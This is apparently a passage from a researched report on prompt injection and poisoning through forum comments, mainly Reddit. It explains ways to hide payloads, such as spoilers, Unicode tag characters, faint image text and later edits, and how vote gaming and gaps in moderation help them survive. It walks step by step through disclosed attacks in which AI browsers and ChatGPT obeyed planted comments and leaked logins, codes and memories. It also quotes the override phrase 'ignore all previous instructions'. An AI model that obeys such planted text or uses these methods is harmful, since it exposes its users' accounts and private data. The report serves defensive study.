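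Standard Markdown also lets a writer give a link a title, which browsers show when the reader hovers over the link. Markdown Guide lists links as supported on Reddit but has no separate entry for titles. Titles would remain in the raw text whether or not Reddit supports them, but only an agent using the feed is sure to receive them.

An attacker can't hide text from people in a post's title, because Reddit shows it in large type at the top of the thread. The title is still useful to an attacker because it comes first, so software that cuts off long pages will almost always keep it.

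Some standard Markdown constructions produce no output, such as a link definition that the writer never uses. If Reddit's parser, the program that converts Markdown to HTML, follows the standard, the definition's text stays in "body" but never reaches "body_html", the DOM or the screen. Only an agent that reads the raw text in "body" would then see a payload hidden there. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on Reddit. Developers can avoid the problem by giving the model text from "body_html" instead.

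HTML comments, which are notes in a page's code that browsers don't display, can't hide text on Reddit. Markdown Guide lists HTML as unsupported, and according to the GitHub wiki page, Reddit escapes angle brackets, replacing them with codes that browsers display as ordinary characters, so an HTML comment would appear in full. Subreddit wiki pages are a small exception. npm's *snudown-js*, a port of a Markdown parser that Reddit has used, has a separate function for wiki pages that lets HTML table tags through, but not HTML comments.

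### Images and invisible characters

Contributors can't insert images with Markdown and have to use Reddit's own upload tool, according to Markdown Guide and *Reddit 101*, a guide by the post-scheduling company Postpone. People see the words in an uploaded image, and so do agents that work from screenshots. An agent that reads the DOM typically gets only the image's address and perhaps a description.

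Reddit contributors have full control over colour only in images. Comet lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025), Chaikin and Sahib attacked it with instructions written in faint light blue on a yellow background, which a person would hardly notice. Comet extracted the words and passed them to its model without separating them from the user's question. The researchers suspect that Comet used text recognition but couldn't confirm this because its code is not public.

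They did not show this attack on Reddit, where it would face further obstacles. Reddit may resize or compress an uploaded image, which could blur the faint lettering. The user also has to take a screenshot that includes the image, whereas in the spoiler attack the user only had to ask for a summary of the page.

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each text character, includes "tag" characters that mirror the basic English letters, digits and punctuation marks. Browsers don't display them, but a language model receives characters as numbers and can often work out which letters the tags stand for. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024) describes how an attacker can use them to hide a message in text that looks empty or harmless. By then, Microsoft had fixed a flaw in its Copilot assistant that involved this technique.

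Some platforms remove these characters. WordPress, the most widely used blogging software, appears to strip them from the text it stores, according to Language Log. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, removes them later, in the connector that gives AI agents access to its contents. A copy of the connector's code on Glama, a directory of such tools, includes a filter for titles and bodies that deletes tag characters, several kinds of zero-width characters and the controls that reverse the direction of text.

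It is unclear whether tag characters survive posting on Reddit. If they do, agents that read the DOM or the feed would receive them, but a screenshot would not show them. Agent developers can strip these characters without Reddit's help, because ordinary comments almost never need them. A few flag emoji, such as Scotland's, depend on them and would stop displaying properly.

### Later edits

Reddit users can edit their comments after posting. An attacker could post something useful, wait for it to collect votes and replies, and then replace it with a payload. People who approved of the original would not know about the change unless they returned to the thread.

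The API's "edited" field is false for an unchanged comment and normally gives the time of the last edit for a changed one, though for some old edited comments it is only "true". Neither the old wiki page nor PRAW's documentation lists a field for the previous wording, so an agent can learn that a comment changed but not what it used to say. A cautious developer could treat a recent edit to an old comment as a warning sign, but this would also flag harmless edits such as spelling corrections.

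Search engine snippets can lag behind edits and deletions. After someone edits a payload into a comment, the snippet may still contain the harmless original, so the payload has no effect until the search engine updates its copy. If a moderator then deletes the comment, the payload may stay in the snippet for a while. Both effects follow from how search engines work, but no published experiment has measured them for planted Reddit comments. Zernio notes that nobody can edit a post's title after posting, so an attacker can't add a payload there later.

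### No white text on Reddit

A Reddit contributor can't choose the colour or font of a comment, add a script, move text off the screen or change any other part of the page. Markdown Guide lists neither HTML nor highlighting among the supported features. The closest option to styling is superscript, which makes words smaller but still legible. Moderators have had more control. The old wiki page mentions subreddit-specific style classes, which let a forum have its own design, but commenters who aren't moderators have no access to them.

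Some press accounts of the Comet attack conflict with the original report on how the instructions were hidden. Tangermann, in *Using an AI Browser Lets Hackers Drain Your Bank Account*, calls the payload "whited-out" and says an attacker could hide instructions in a Reddit or Facebook post as white text on a white background. In the original report, Chaikin and Sahib mention white text only for websites the attacker controls. They list social media comments as a separate route and say the instructions in their Reddit demonstration were behind a spoiler tag.

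The two methods are easy to confuse because the report describes them in the same paragraph and calls the instructions "hidden" in both cases, but the difference affects which defences would work. A filter that looks for text in the same colour as its background could catch hidden instructions on an attacker-owned page. On Reddit, it might miss the payload or flag every spoiler on the site, because any concealment there comes from Reddit's own formatting and looks the same whether the text is an attack or a plot spoiler.

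### Length limits and truncation

Reddit allows 300 characters in a post's title, 40,000 in its body and 10,000 in a comment. Character Counter and Postiz, which make tools for writing posts, both list these limits, and Zernio lists the same ones for titles and bodies. Postiz estimates that 40,000 characters is about 6,000 to 8,000 words, so a comment can hold roughly 1,500 to 2,000 words.

Known payloads are far shorter than Reddit's length limits. The sentence that Zhang and colleagues used to recommend a fictional restaurant near Austin has about 80 characters, which is less than 1% of the limit for a comment and would fit in a title. The longest text they planted had about 131 words, less than a tenth of the comment limit. Payloads that take over an agent may need to be longer because they describe several steps, but the Comet payload directed the browser through account pages and an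 inbox and still fitted into one comment. Reddit would therefore need extremely strict limits to stop such attacks, and even much looser ones would get in the way of ordinary discussion.

The agent's software imposes much tighter length limits than the platform does. A single maximum-length comment would exceed the 1,000 words that Co-STORM keeps per turn from all its sources combined, and a search snippet could hold only a sentence of it.

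Position therefore matters more than length. A full Reddit thread in the Cornell study usually had between 2,000 and 19,000 characters. A thread at the upper end has around 3,000 words, so a comment at the bottom would be far outside Co-STORM's word limit even if the thread were the only source. The researchers deliberately put their text at the end, where it was least likely to reach the model. With three target pages, the planted text reached Co-STORM in 66.1% of runs when the system used snippets, but in only 35.7% when it used full threads. For STORM, which keeps 4,000 words, the figure fell from 87.5% to 75.6%. Truncation is a plausible cause, and STORM's smaller drop is consistent with its higher limit, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this separately.

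An attacker can try to move a comment closer to the top by replying to a popular one or by collecting votes. Both methods depend on other people's behaviour or on fake accounts, whereas working within the character limit does not.

These limits come from three research systems, and commercial products may keep much more text. Chaikin and Sahib report that Comet sent only part of a page to its model, but they don't say how much. As it becomes cheaper for models to process longer texts, developers will have less reason to cut threads short, and comments near the bottom will reach more agents.

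### Markup on GitHub, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange

Other sites that anyone can post on let writers hide text in ways that Reddit doesn't. GitHub accepts some HTML in its issue threads, including HTML comments, which don't appear on the rendered page but remain in the source text that coding agents commonly receive. The invisible-character filter in GitHub's connector wouldn't remove these comments, because they consist of ordinary characters. GitHub also lets writers put text in a collapsed section that readers must click to open.

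Wikipedia's markup also permits HTML comments and lets editors set the colour of text, so the white-on-white method that press reports said was used on Reddit would be possible there. Zhang and colleagues point out that a stranger on Reddit can only add text, whereas a Wikipedia editor can change existing sentences. An attacker could therefore make a false claim look like long-established text. But Wikipedia keeps a public history of every version, so other editors can see what changed and reverse it.

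Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, has spoiler blocks like Reddit's and accepts HTML comments in a post's source. Many smaller forums run on Discourse, whose guide *Formatting posts using markdown, BBCode, and HTML* describes spoilers and blocks that expand when clicked.

A defence that works on one of these sites may therefore fail on another. An agent that reads only a page's rendered text would avoid an HTML comment on GitHub but could still receive the contents of a spoiler on Reddit.

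### Comments in scraped pages

Many agents download a page's HTML instead of opening the page in a browser, then use an extraction tool to remove menus, advertisements and other clutter. The tool might also remove the comments, in which case a planted comment would never reach the model.

In July 2026, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues tested this in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They were studying how planted comments could get into language models' training data, but the first steps, downloading a page and extracting its text, are the same for an agent. To avoid affecting real websites, they set up WordPress on their own computers with its default settings, which allowed anonymous comments. They tried three automated ways of posting comments, and all three worked without an account.

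They then captured a page both as the server sent it and after a browser ran its scripts. The planted comment was identical in both versions. Resiliparse, a widely used extraction tool, kept the comment and the supposed commenter's name.

Graf and colleagues also ran a larger simulation, because one success on a default installation is weak evidence about the variety of real sites. They took real pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran the extraction tool on the results. The tool kept the planted text in 71.9% of cases. A tool designed to remove comments, which the researchers suggest as a defence, would presumably keep it less often.

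WordPress was a sensible choice for the check because it was present on 85.2% of the sampled pages with comments, but the result doesn't transfer directly to Reddit. Reddit blocks simple page requests, and if a site loads its comments through scripts, a program that doesn't run scripts will get the page without them. If an agent does obtain a thread's HTML with the comments included, the finding makes it likely that they will also survive extraction.

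Paid advertisements also let outsiders put content on someone else's page, but they get much less text into the page's own HTML than comments do. When Graf and colleagues opened 10,000 pages in a full browser, about three quarters of the advertising slots contained a frame from another website, and the surrounding page can't read such a frame's contents. None of the slots with readable text contained words written by an advertiser. Advertisements may still reach an agent that reads screenshots.

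### Payloads in plain view

Rewriting a page also tends to remove artificial-looking text. Graf and colleagues took pages containing planted text and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them in the style of Wikipedia, a kind of rewriting some developers use to improve training data. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of the pages and questions repeated word for word in 1.0%, while a plain statement that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Agents that summarise their sources before answering may also remove artificial-looking text, though the researchers did not test this.

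Even an attacker who wants to take over an agent doesn't always need to hide the instructions. Chaikin and Sahib found that Fellou, another browser with a built-in agent, somewhat resisted hidden instructions but still obeyed visible ones on a web page. Shapira and colleagues wrote their payloads as visible comments and notices that appeared to help with the user's task, for instance by suggesting another page for a more complete analysis. A person might mistake such a comment for clumsy advertising and scroll past it.

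An attacker who only wants to slant an agent's answer has even less to hide. A false restaurant recommendation appears as the same text in the text box, on the screen, in the DOM and in the feed, so neither a moderator who opens every spoiler nor a filter that compares the page with its source would detect anything unusual.

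## Field reports: moderation, voting and planted posts on live forums

A false recommendation in visible text has no telltale markup, so stopping it is up to the people and programs that look after the forum. On Reddit these are the company's spam detection, each subreddit's automatic rules, its volunteer moderators and everyone who votes. Hal Triedman told 404 Media that language models in effect rely on these moderators to decide whom to trust. Moderators say companies are already planting posts to influence chatbots. There is much less evidence of anyone planting instructions on forums to take over agents.

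### The filters a comment meets

According to Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*, Reddit looks for suspicious signals when someone opens an account and uses language models to find coordinated fake activity that older systems missed.

A comment then has to pass the subreddit's own rules. Moderators write these for AutoModerator, a program that checks each new post and comment. A rule can require a minimum account age or karma, the score an account earns from other people's votes. It can also look for particular words or links. AutoModerator removes a comment that breaks a rule or holds it for a moderator to review.

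Age and karma rules work well against accounts opened for a single campaign, but an attacker can get around them by waiting, or by buying an old account, as Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) describes.

Keyword rules work better against attempts to take over an agent than against promotion, because no list can catch praise for a restaurant the moderators have never heard of. Of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web, 95% followed one of 54 templates, and nearly all told the model to drop its current task. A short list of phrases would catch most of them, but it would also catch people who quote those phrases as a joke. The researchers had found these instructions by searching for known phrases, so the sample was bound to look repetitive. Their search missed instructions with original wording, and a moderator's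 list would miss them too.

People have to catch what the automatic rules miss. Reddit relies heavily on its users to remove content that breaks its rules, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). The site has more than 100,000 active communities, and the quality of moderation varies among them. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of misinformation on Reddit by Corsi, Seger and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that users moderated significantly more in highly institutionalised communities, while other communities consistently upvoted material from unreliable sources. How well a planted comment does therefore depends a good deal on the community where the attacker posts it.

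### Votes and position in the thread

Reddit normally shows comments in an order it labels "Best". In the code that Reddit once published, this order depends on the lower end of a confidence interval for the share of voters who like a comment (the Wilson score interval). For a comment with n votes, of which a share p are upvotes:

score = [p + z²/(2n) − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

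The constant z is about 1.28, which corresponds to 80% confidence. The formula stops a comment with a single upvote from outranking one that hundreds of people liked. But 20 upvotes and no downvotes give a score of 0.92, while 100 upvotes and 20 downvotes give only 0.79. A new comment can therefore overtake a popular one after fairly few upvotes, as long as nobody downvotes it. Reddit may have changed the formula since it stopped publishing its code.

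This makes votes worth buying. Novaknown points to a seller that charges $0.02 per upvote, and it estimates that 20 votes, or about 40 cents, would lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote. The estimate simply multiplies the price by the number of votes, and the article reports no test of whether bought votes last. Reddit revokes nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day, according to PPC Land (2026), so some bought votes must be removed.

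When an agent's software cuts off a long thread, comments nearer the top are more likely to be kept. Besides fake upvotes, Zhang and colleagues mention replying to the top comment as a way to move up. Reddit shows replies directly under the comment they answer, before the next independent comment, so a reply with hardly any votes can appear near the top of the page if the top comment has few other replies.

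Votes have less influence on what some agents read. A search engine chooses its snippet partly by how well the text matches the query, so it can pick a sentence from far down the thread. A developer who uses Reddit's API can ask for the newest comments first, which would favour a planted comment that nobody has voted on yet.

### What voters and moderators miss

Voters have no reason to vote down a payload behind a spoiler tag they never open. When the text is visible, they may vote on whether it is useful or funny, and they usually can't tell who wrote it or why. Tingwei Zhang told 404 Media that wording alone rarely distinguishes a poisoned comment from a real one. Real users also recommend good restaurants, and a moderator can't forbid recommendations just because one might mislead a language model.

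An account's posting history used to help moderators spot planted posts, since an account that praises the same brand in ten forums looks suspicious. Reddit has since let users hide their history. In August 2025, moderators reported that bot farms were using this option to avoid detection, according to PPC Land. Reddit's systems can still access hidden histories, but volunteer moderators have lost some of this evidence.

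The best-known failure of this kind, the glue-on-pizza answer that Google's AI Overviews gave in 2024, had no attacker. The answer came from a Reddit comment that people reading the thread could recognise as a joke, so voters and moderators had little reason to remove it. Moderation keeps a forum pleasant and on topic for people who understand the context. A false comment can meet that standard, and a promoter can exploit this deliberately.

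Later edits create another gap. Moderators can set AutoModerator to check edited text again, but the votes for the original wording still count.

The joke was 11 years old, which also matters because a thread that has dropped out of people's feeds may still rank well in search. ChatGPT accepted results up to ten years old in the subreddit search described earlier. Few people will see a new comment in such a thread and be able to report it or vote it down. Moderators can list all new comments in their subreddit, whatever the age of the thread, but in a busy forum they depend on reports. They can also block this route by closing threads to new comments and votes after six months, as some subreddits do.

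Plausible false text can last for years on Wikipedia, even though every edit is public. Zhang and colleagues cite the "Zhemao" hoaxes, hundreds of invented articles about Russian history that one editor wrote on the Chinese Wikipedia. Nobody exposed them for more than a decade.

### Promotion aimed at chatbots

The clearest report from a live forum comes from r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements, experimental drugs and longevity. In 2026 its moderators announced a ban on new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* quotes their explanation that "companies are using us for AEO". AEO, or AI-engine optimization, means getting a brand into chatbots' answers. The moderators also blamed growing interest in peptides and a flood of AI-written posts.

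Banning the whole subject of peptides also silences people with honest questions, and moderators would be unlikely to choose it if they could reliably identify the planted posts. A ban on new posts also leaves older threads up, and search engines can still find them.

After that article appeared, a moderator of the subreddit sent 404 Media an example. Someone had posted screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses and asked for advice about high cholesterol. Once several people had replied, the poster edited the post to add a link to the app, saying that people kept asking about it. The moderator, who believes the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments, eventually deleted the thread.

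404 Media gives only the moderator's side. An ordinary user might have added the same link after people asked about the app, though the alleged bots would be harder to explain. Whoever wrote the post, it shows why edits are a problem, because the first people to reply saw a request for medical advice with no link.

Evidence from Reddit and from marketing companies also supports the moderators' general claim. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle, Reddit is fighting a new kind of spam, stealth marketing by brands that want chatbots to mention them. Some companies openly sell this service. RedRover, for example, advertises brand placements on Reddit that are meant to change AI search results, according to 404 Media.

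The results of these campaigns are less certain, because none of these reports compares a chatbot's answers before and after one. Moderators also have to infer the motive, since a post that tries to sell peptides to human readers can look exactly like one written for ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues responded to the reports by simulating such an attack on questions about supplements, without posting anything. They write that one supplements forum changed its moderation after publicity about their paper. If they mean r/biohackers, the publicity can't have been 404 Media's article on the paper, because 404 Media had reported the ban a week earlier.

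### Reddit's checks for human users

Reddit told 404 Media that it has spent 20 years detecting manipulated content and fake accounts. It added that attempts to gain visibility in chatbots can backfire when users notice that a post isn't authentic. This is probably true of clumsy advertising, but it doesn't apply to a post that users take for a genuine opinion.

Reddit's main new measure concerns automated accounts. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced labels for permitted bots and checks on suspicious accounts in a post on March 25, 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). The "[App]" label began to appear on permitted bots' profiles on March 31 (Help Net Security, *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*, 2026).

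Reddit may require an account that shows signs of automation, such as writing or posting unusually fast, to prove that a person runs it. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the first methods were Face ID and passkeys, which work on the user's own device, and that Reddit was considering World ID, a system that scans faces. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. Huffman said the checks would be rare and not affect most users.

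According to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026), Huffman wrote that Reddit needs to know only whether an account has a human owner and doesn't want to learn who the owner is. This protects anonymity but limits what the check can do about planted comments. A marketer who types a false recommendation by hand will pass, and so will someone who pastes in text from a chatbot. Slashdot notes that writing posts with AI doesn't break Reddit's site-wide policies. Unlocking a phone also doesn't show how many other accounts its owner runs. The checks should mostly make large automated campaigns harder to run, including those that use bots to vote.

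In November 2026, according to Novaknown, Reddit still asked for proof only from accounts it already suspected. On December 7, Bell (2026) reported in *Reddit is expanding age verification and working on parental controls* that Reddit was expanding age verification, partly to help it become a site for logged-in users only. An age check may put off people who open accounts in bulk, but an adult who wants to plant a comment can pass it.

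In August, Reddit also gave more moderators access to Rules Hub, a moderation tool that relies on AI, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*.

Triedman mentioned stricter options to 404 Media, such as requiring biometric verification for every comment or limiting who can paste text, but didn't recommend them. Such measures become more disruptive the stricter they are. Zhang thinks the problem is more the responsibility of AI companies, whose products repeat the false claims.

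### How long planted text stays up

Reddit has published several figures about its defences in 2026 through Huffman's posts and company statements, as reported by PPC Land, Hutchinson and MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026).

| Reddit's figure | What it counts | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 23 million a day | Views of spam that Reddit prevented | Views of spam that got through |
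| About 25,000 a day | Spam posts and comments stopped | How many it missed |
| 20% lower than a year earlier | Users' exposure to spam | The level of exposure |
| Nearly 2 million a day | Inauthentic votes revoked | How long they counted first |
| 100,000 a day | Automated accounts removed | Accounts that people run by hand |
| Under five seconds, down from hours | Time to act on hateful or violent content | Time to act on covert promotion |

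The figures show that Reddit removes spam on a large scale, but they can't be used to calculate what share of planted comments survive, because Reddit can't count the ones it fails to detect. If the first two figures cover the same content, each blocked item would have had about 920 views on average. Reddit may therefore be best at catching spam that is about to reach many people, whereas a planted comment in an old thread can succeed with hardly any human readers.

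The last figure in the table seems to be the only removal time Reddit has published, and it doesn't cover promotion. A program can often recognise a threat or a slur from the words alone, so how fast it catches those is a poor guide to how fast Reddit finds a fake restaurant review. Reddit's regular transparency reports count removals, but a count doesn't show how long each item was online.

How long a comment lasts matters because search engines need time to find it. Suppose a comment stays up for T days, search engines take d days to index it, and agents then read it r times a day. Ignoring any copies that outlast the comment, the expected number of readings is:

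readings = r × max(0, T − d)

As an invented example, suppose a comment takes three days to appear in search results and agents then read it five times a day. If moderators delete it on the second day, agents never read it through search, but if it stays up for 30 days, they read it 135 times. Fast moderation could therefore block this route entirely, while slow moderation would achieve little. For an agent that uses Reddit's data feed, the delay could be close to zero.

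Zhang and colleagues did not measure T because they considered it unethical to post false recommendations on real sites. They expect an attacker might have to keep reposting in a strictly moderated community, while planted text would last longer on small forums.

The nearest substitute comes from Khodayari and colleagues. In January 2026 they rechecked the 4,608 planted instructions they had found in pages' HTML elements, mostly in an archive from October 2025. About 34% were gone. Moderators don't account for all of these, because some disappeared with expired job listings or changed forms, and some sites may have shown the researchers' browser a different page.

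Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained a planted instruction in that copy. Many planted instructions are therefore old, but this is weak evidence of how likely a new one is to last, because the sample left out any that had been removed by October. Most of the instructions also came from the sites' own operators, who had no reason to delete them.

### Scans for planted instructions

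Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, or 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They found 27,860 matches. Two reviewers sorted these, partly in groups of near-identical cases, and confirmed 12,075 (43%) as prompt injections. The others included tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. The researchers added 3,312 instructions from Censys and Shodan, which catalogue internet-connected machines. Because they found these by searching for the same phrases, the additional cases can't be used to estimate how common planted instructions are.

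Users had contributed 220 instructions, for instance in comments on forums, blogs or social media. These were on 127 pages at 81 hosts, or about one page in every 9.4 million. The researchers call their totals a lower bound because a phrase search misses new wording, most other languages and text in images.

It isn't clear how many of the 220 were attacks, because Khodayari and colleagues sorted the whole collection by purpose without separating the instructions posted by users. Of all 15,387 instructions, the largest group was meant to make a model produce garbage, often to spoil scrapers' work. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or a system's hidden instructions. Some were defensive, such as those asking any AI that replies on a forum to include a particular word so that it reveals itself. A forum user who writes "ignore all previous instructions" may just be teasing a suspected bot.

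The researchers also tested whether 13 models would follow 100 of the instructions they had found. They asked each model to summarise the pages containing the instructions, with each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. Models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text and in 1.1% when they received HTML, which often reveals that text is hidden. The two closed models, including GPT-5.4, complied in 0.6% of all their runs. The plain-text result is more relevant to forums, where a visible comment looks like ordinary content in any format. But most of these instructions were crude and the models only had to write a summary, so the rates don't apply to a carefully written comment read by an agent with access to someone's email.

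Google scanned several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages, for prompt injections. It searched for known phrases, had Gemini judge whether the text was out of place on its page, and then had people check the results. Most of what it found was pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries or efforts to keep agents away. The few malicious examples were unsophisticated. Malicious detections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the underlying numbers, so the increase could be from a very small base.

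Both scans included forums and blog comments, but they probably contained few Reddit threads, if any. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling. In mid-2024 Reddit changed its robots.txt, the file that sets rules for crawlers, and in effect left Google as the only search engine with automated access, according to PPC Land. Both scans used only Common Crawl editions from after that change. Google says prompt injections have appeared on social media and that it was leaving them for a separate study.

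Two security companies have published evidence from other sources. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes hidden instructions seen in Palo Alto Networks' internet monitoring data, but Khodayari and colleagues note that the report doesn't estimate how common such instructions are. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint published its own findings in the same week as Google.

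In *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Keane (2026) looked for injections among 137,014 items from Moltbook, a social platform where most users are AI agents. Moltbook is a poor substitute for Reddit because its agents write the posts as well as read them, and there are few human readers to object.

None of these scans or field reports documents a Reddit comment posted by an attacker, rather than a researcher, to take over somebody's agent. The two large scans were very unlikely to find one because they barely covered Reddit, and moderators who delete an odd-looking comment cannot tell whether an agent has already acted on it.

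## Case reports: disclosed attacks through comments

The evidence that a comment can take over an agent comes from attacks staged by security researchers. In August 2025 the browser maker Brave published an attack on Perplexity's Comet that started from a Reddit comment. In November 2025 the security company Tenable published one on ChatGPT that started from a blog comment. Researchers have disclosed many more attacks on AI browsers since then, but most begin with a link, a browser extension or a page the attacker owns, so they are less relevant to forums.

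### The Comet attack step by step

Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which was developing its assistant, Leo, to browse the web for users. While comparing Leo with similar products, they found that Comet sent part of the open page to its model without separating the page's text from the user's request.

In their demonstration, a user opens a Reddit thread containing a comment behind a spoiler tag and clicks Comet's button for summarising the page. The user does nothing more. The comment directs the assistant through four steps:

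1. The assistant opens the user's Perplexity account page and copies the email address. This depends on the user being logged in to Perplexity, which is likely for someone using Perplexity's own browser.
2. It goes to Perplexity's login page and requests a one-time code for that email address. Perplexity would normally recognise the user and skip the login, so the comment gives the address with an extra dot at the end of the domain name. The dotted address leads to the same servers, but the browser treats it as a different site and doesn't send the cookie that proves the user is logged in.
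3. It opens Gmail, where the user is also logged in, and reads the code in Perplexity's email.
4. It posts the email address and the code on Reddit as a reply to the attacker's comment. Since Reddit requires an account for commenting, the user has to be logged in there too.

The attacker reads the reply and uses the code to log in to the victim's Perplexity account.

Reddit therefore both delivered the instructions and carried the stolen data back to the attacker. An attacker who steals data usually needs a server to receive it, and security software may block traffic to an unfamiliar address. Here the data went to a site the user was already visiting, as an ordinary reply from the user's account. The attacker didn't have to watch the thread, because Reddit notifies people of replies to their comments.

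This return route also has drawbacks for an attacker. Anyone else reading the thread could see the code and use it first. One-time codes usually expire within minutes, so the attacker has to use them quickly. Several replies containing email addresses and codes would also look very strange to a moderator.

One person on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, noted that the malicious comment told the browser in clear language to get login information and post it in the thread. A moderator who opened the spoiler would have understood it at once, but a user who wanted a summary could easily have missed it. Another person asked whether the attack would work from deep in the replies, where an attacker might not need a spoiler tag. Chaikin and Sahib don't answer this. The comment's position may have mattered, since Comet read only part of the page.

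Some coverage described more serious damage than the demonstration caused. Tangermann's headline was about drained bank accounts, but the researchers took over a Perplexity account and only warned that the same method might reach a bank.

### Why the same-origin policy did not help

Under the same-origin policy, a browser blocks a script on one site from reading data from another if the two differ in protocol, domain name or port. The Comet attack didn't use a script, so the policy didn't apply.

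Comet's assistant read the code on Gmail, kept it in its context and typed it into a form on Reddit. The same-origin policy did not prevent this because it does not restrict what a person remembers from one page and types into another, and the assistant could move data in the same way. Chaikin and Sahib add that cross-origin resource sharing, which lets websites allow exceptions to the policy, gave no protection either.

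The attack took advantage of the way browsers keep sites apart. The browser treated the dotted address as a different site, so it did not send the login cookie, which made it easier for the assistant to request a new code.

Other browsers have similar weaknesses. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined seven browsers with AI assistants in January and February 2026. They built a page that displayed another site's page inside a frame. A script on the outer page can't read such a frame, but the agent in OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas could. When the user asked for a summary, the agent followed planted instructions to include the frame's contents and type the summary into a form, which was automatically submitted to the attacker. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet also gave their agents the access this attack needs, but the researchers demonstrated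 the full theft only on Atlas.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in these browsers the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. This supports Brave's explanation, and they work at a university and, unlike Brave, don't sell a browser. However, Microsoft helped fund their work, and its Edge was one of three browsers they considered safer, along with Brave and Firefox. Their exact attack wouldn't work from a Reddit comment, because a commenter can't add a frame or a form to the page.

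### Incomplete fixes and a disputed patch

Chaikin and Sahib reported the flaw to Perplexity on July 25, 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it on July 27 and released a first fix, but Brave tested Comet again the next day and found the fix incomplete. On August 11, Brave gave Perplexity a week's notice that it would publish. A test on August 13 suggested that the attack no longer worked. Brave published its report on August 20.

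Brave later added in a note to the report that further testing had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, and that Brave had reported the problem again. The note has no date, but the programmer Simon Willison mentioned it in a blog post on August 25, so Brave must have added it within five days of publication.

Perplexity replied that it had patched the flaw and that nobody had taken any data. Brave and Perplexity may have meant different things by a fix. A patch can stop the demonstrated comment but not a differently worded one, and Brave's note refers to "the kind of attack described here". Or Perplexity may have fixed the remaining problem later, though Brave's report gives no date for a complete fix.

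A second disclosure suggests that Perplexity hadn't corrected the mistake everywhere. On October 1, six weeks after the first report appeared, Chaikin and Sahib told Perplexity about the attack that exploited the same mistake through faint text in screenshots. The company may have fixed the summary button but missed the screenshot tool.

Outsiders can't easily check Perplexity's statement that nobody took any data. Perplexity can examine its own records of what Comet's assistant did, although malicious requests may be hard to distinguish from the user's own. The published version of the attack would also leave public replies on Reddit until somebody deleted them. Nobody seems to have published a search for such replies, and an attacker could have sent the data elsewhere.

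Brave had a commercial interest in reporting the flaw because it competes with Comet for users. That interest could have influenced which products it examined and how alarming its report sounded. It is a weaker reason to doubt the attack itself, since Perplexity acknowledged the flaw and tried to fix it. Willison objects that Brave was building a similar product with the same basic problem. He quotes Brave's advice to separate the user's instructions from the page and answers that nobody has convincingly shown how to do so inside a language model.

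Brave also has an interest in how people judge the report's influence. Sahib later wrote in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that the work had shaped the debate about AI browsers and that OpenAI had followed several of Brave's recommendations when it released Atlas. Other companies did take up the subject, but the explanation of why they changed their products is Sahib's own.

### From a blog comment to ChatGPT's memories

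ChatGPT had a protection that Comet lacked. Tenable's *HackedGPT* explains that when a user asked about a particular web page, ChatGPT had a second model read it. Tenable calls this model SearchGPT, which is what the model called itself when researchers questioned it. SearchGPT had no access to the user's earlier messages or the "memories" that ChatGPT saves about a person between conversations, so even if a planted instruction took control of it, it had no private data to leak.

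The researchers got around this by using SearchGPT's answer as a second carrier. They set up blogs with filler content and left instructions in the comments. When a user asked ChatGPT to summarise a post, SearchGPT read the comment and ended its summary with new instructions addressed to ChatGPT. The summary became part of the conversation, so when the user sent another message, ChatGPT reread it and followed the instructions in what looked like its own earlier answer.

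Tenable calls this "conversation injection". The separation between the models doesn't prevent it because ChatGPT has to read SearchGPT's answer to make use of the search. The text also gains authority because it starts as a stranger's comment on a web page and ends up among ChatGPT's own words, where a rule about distrusting web pages may no longer apply.

The user might have noticed strange instructions at the end of a summary, so the researchers hid them using a display bug on ChatGPT's website. The bug hid part of a code block from the user, but the model still received all of it.

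The attack also needed a way to get the data out. ChatGPT can show images from the web, and loading an image sends a request to the server that holds it, so an attacker can try to make the model put private information into the image's address. To prevent this, OpenAI used a check called url_safe to block addresses it didn't trust. But Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) reports that the check always allowed addresses at bing.com, and Bing gives every page in its search results a bing.com link that redirects to the page.

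These links are fixed, so an attacker can't add a victim's data to them. The researchers had Bing index a separate page for each letter of the alphabet. ChatGPT could then spell out a word by loading the link for each letter in order, and the researchers' server could record which pages it requested. This method is slow for a long document but practical for a name or a short memory.

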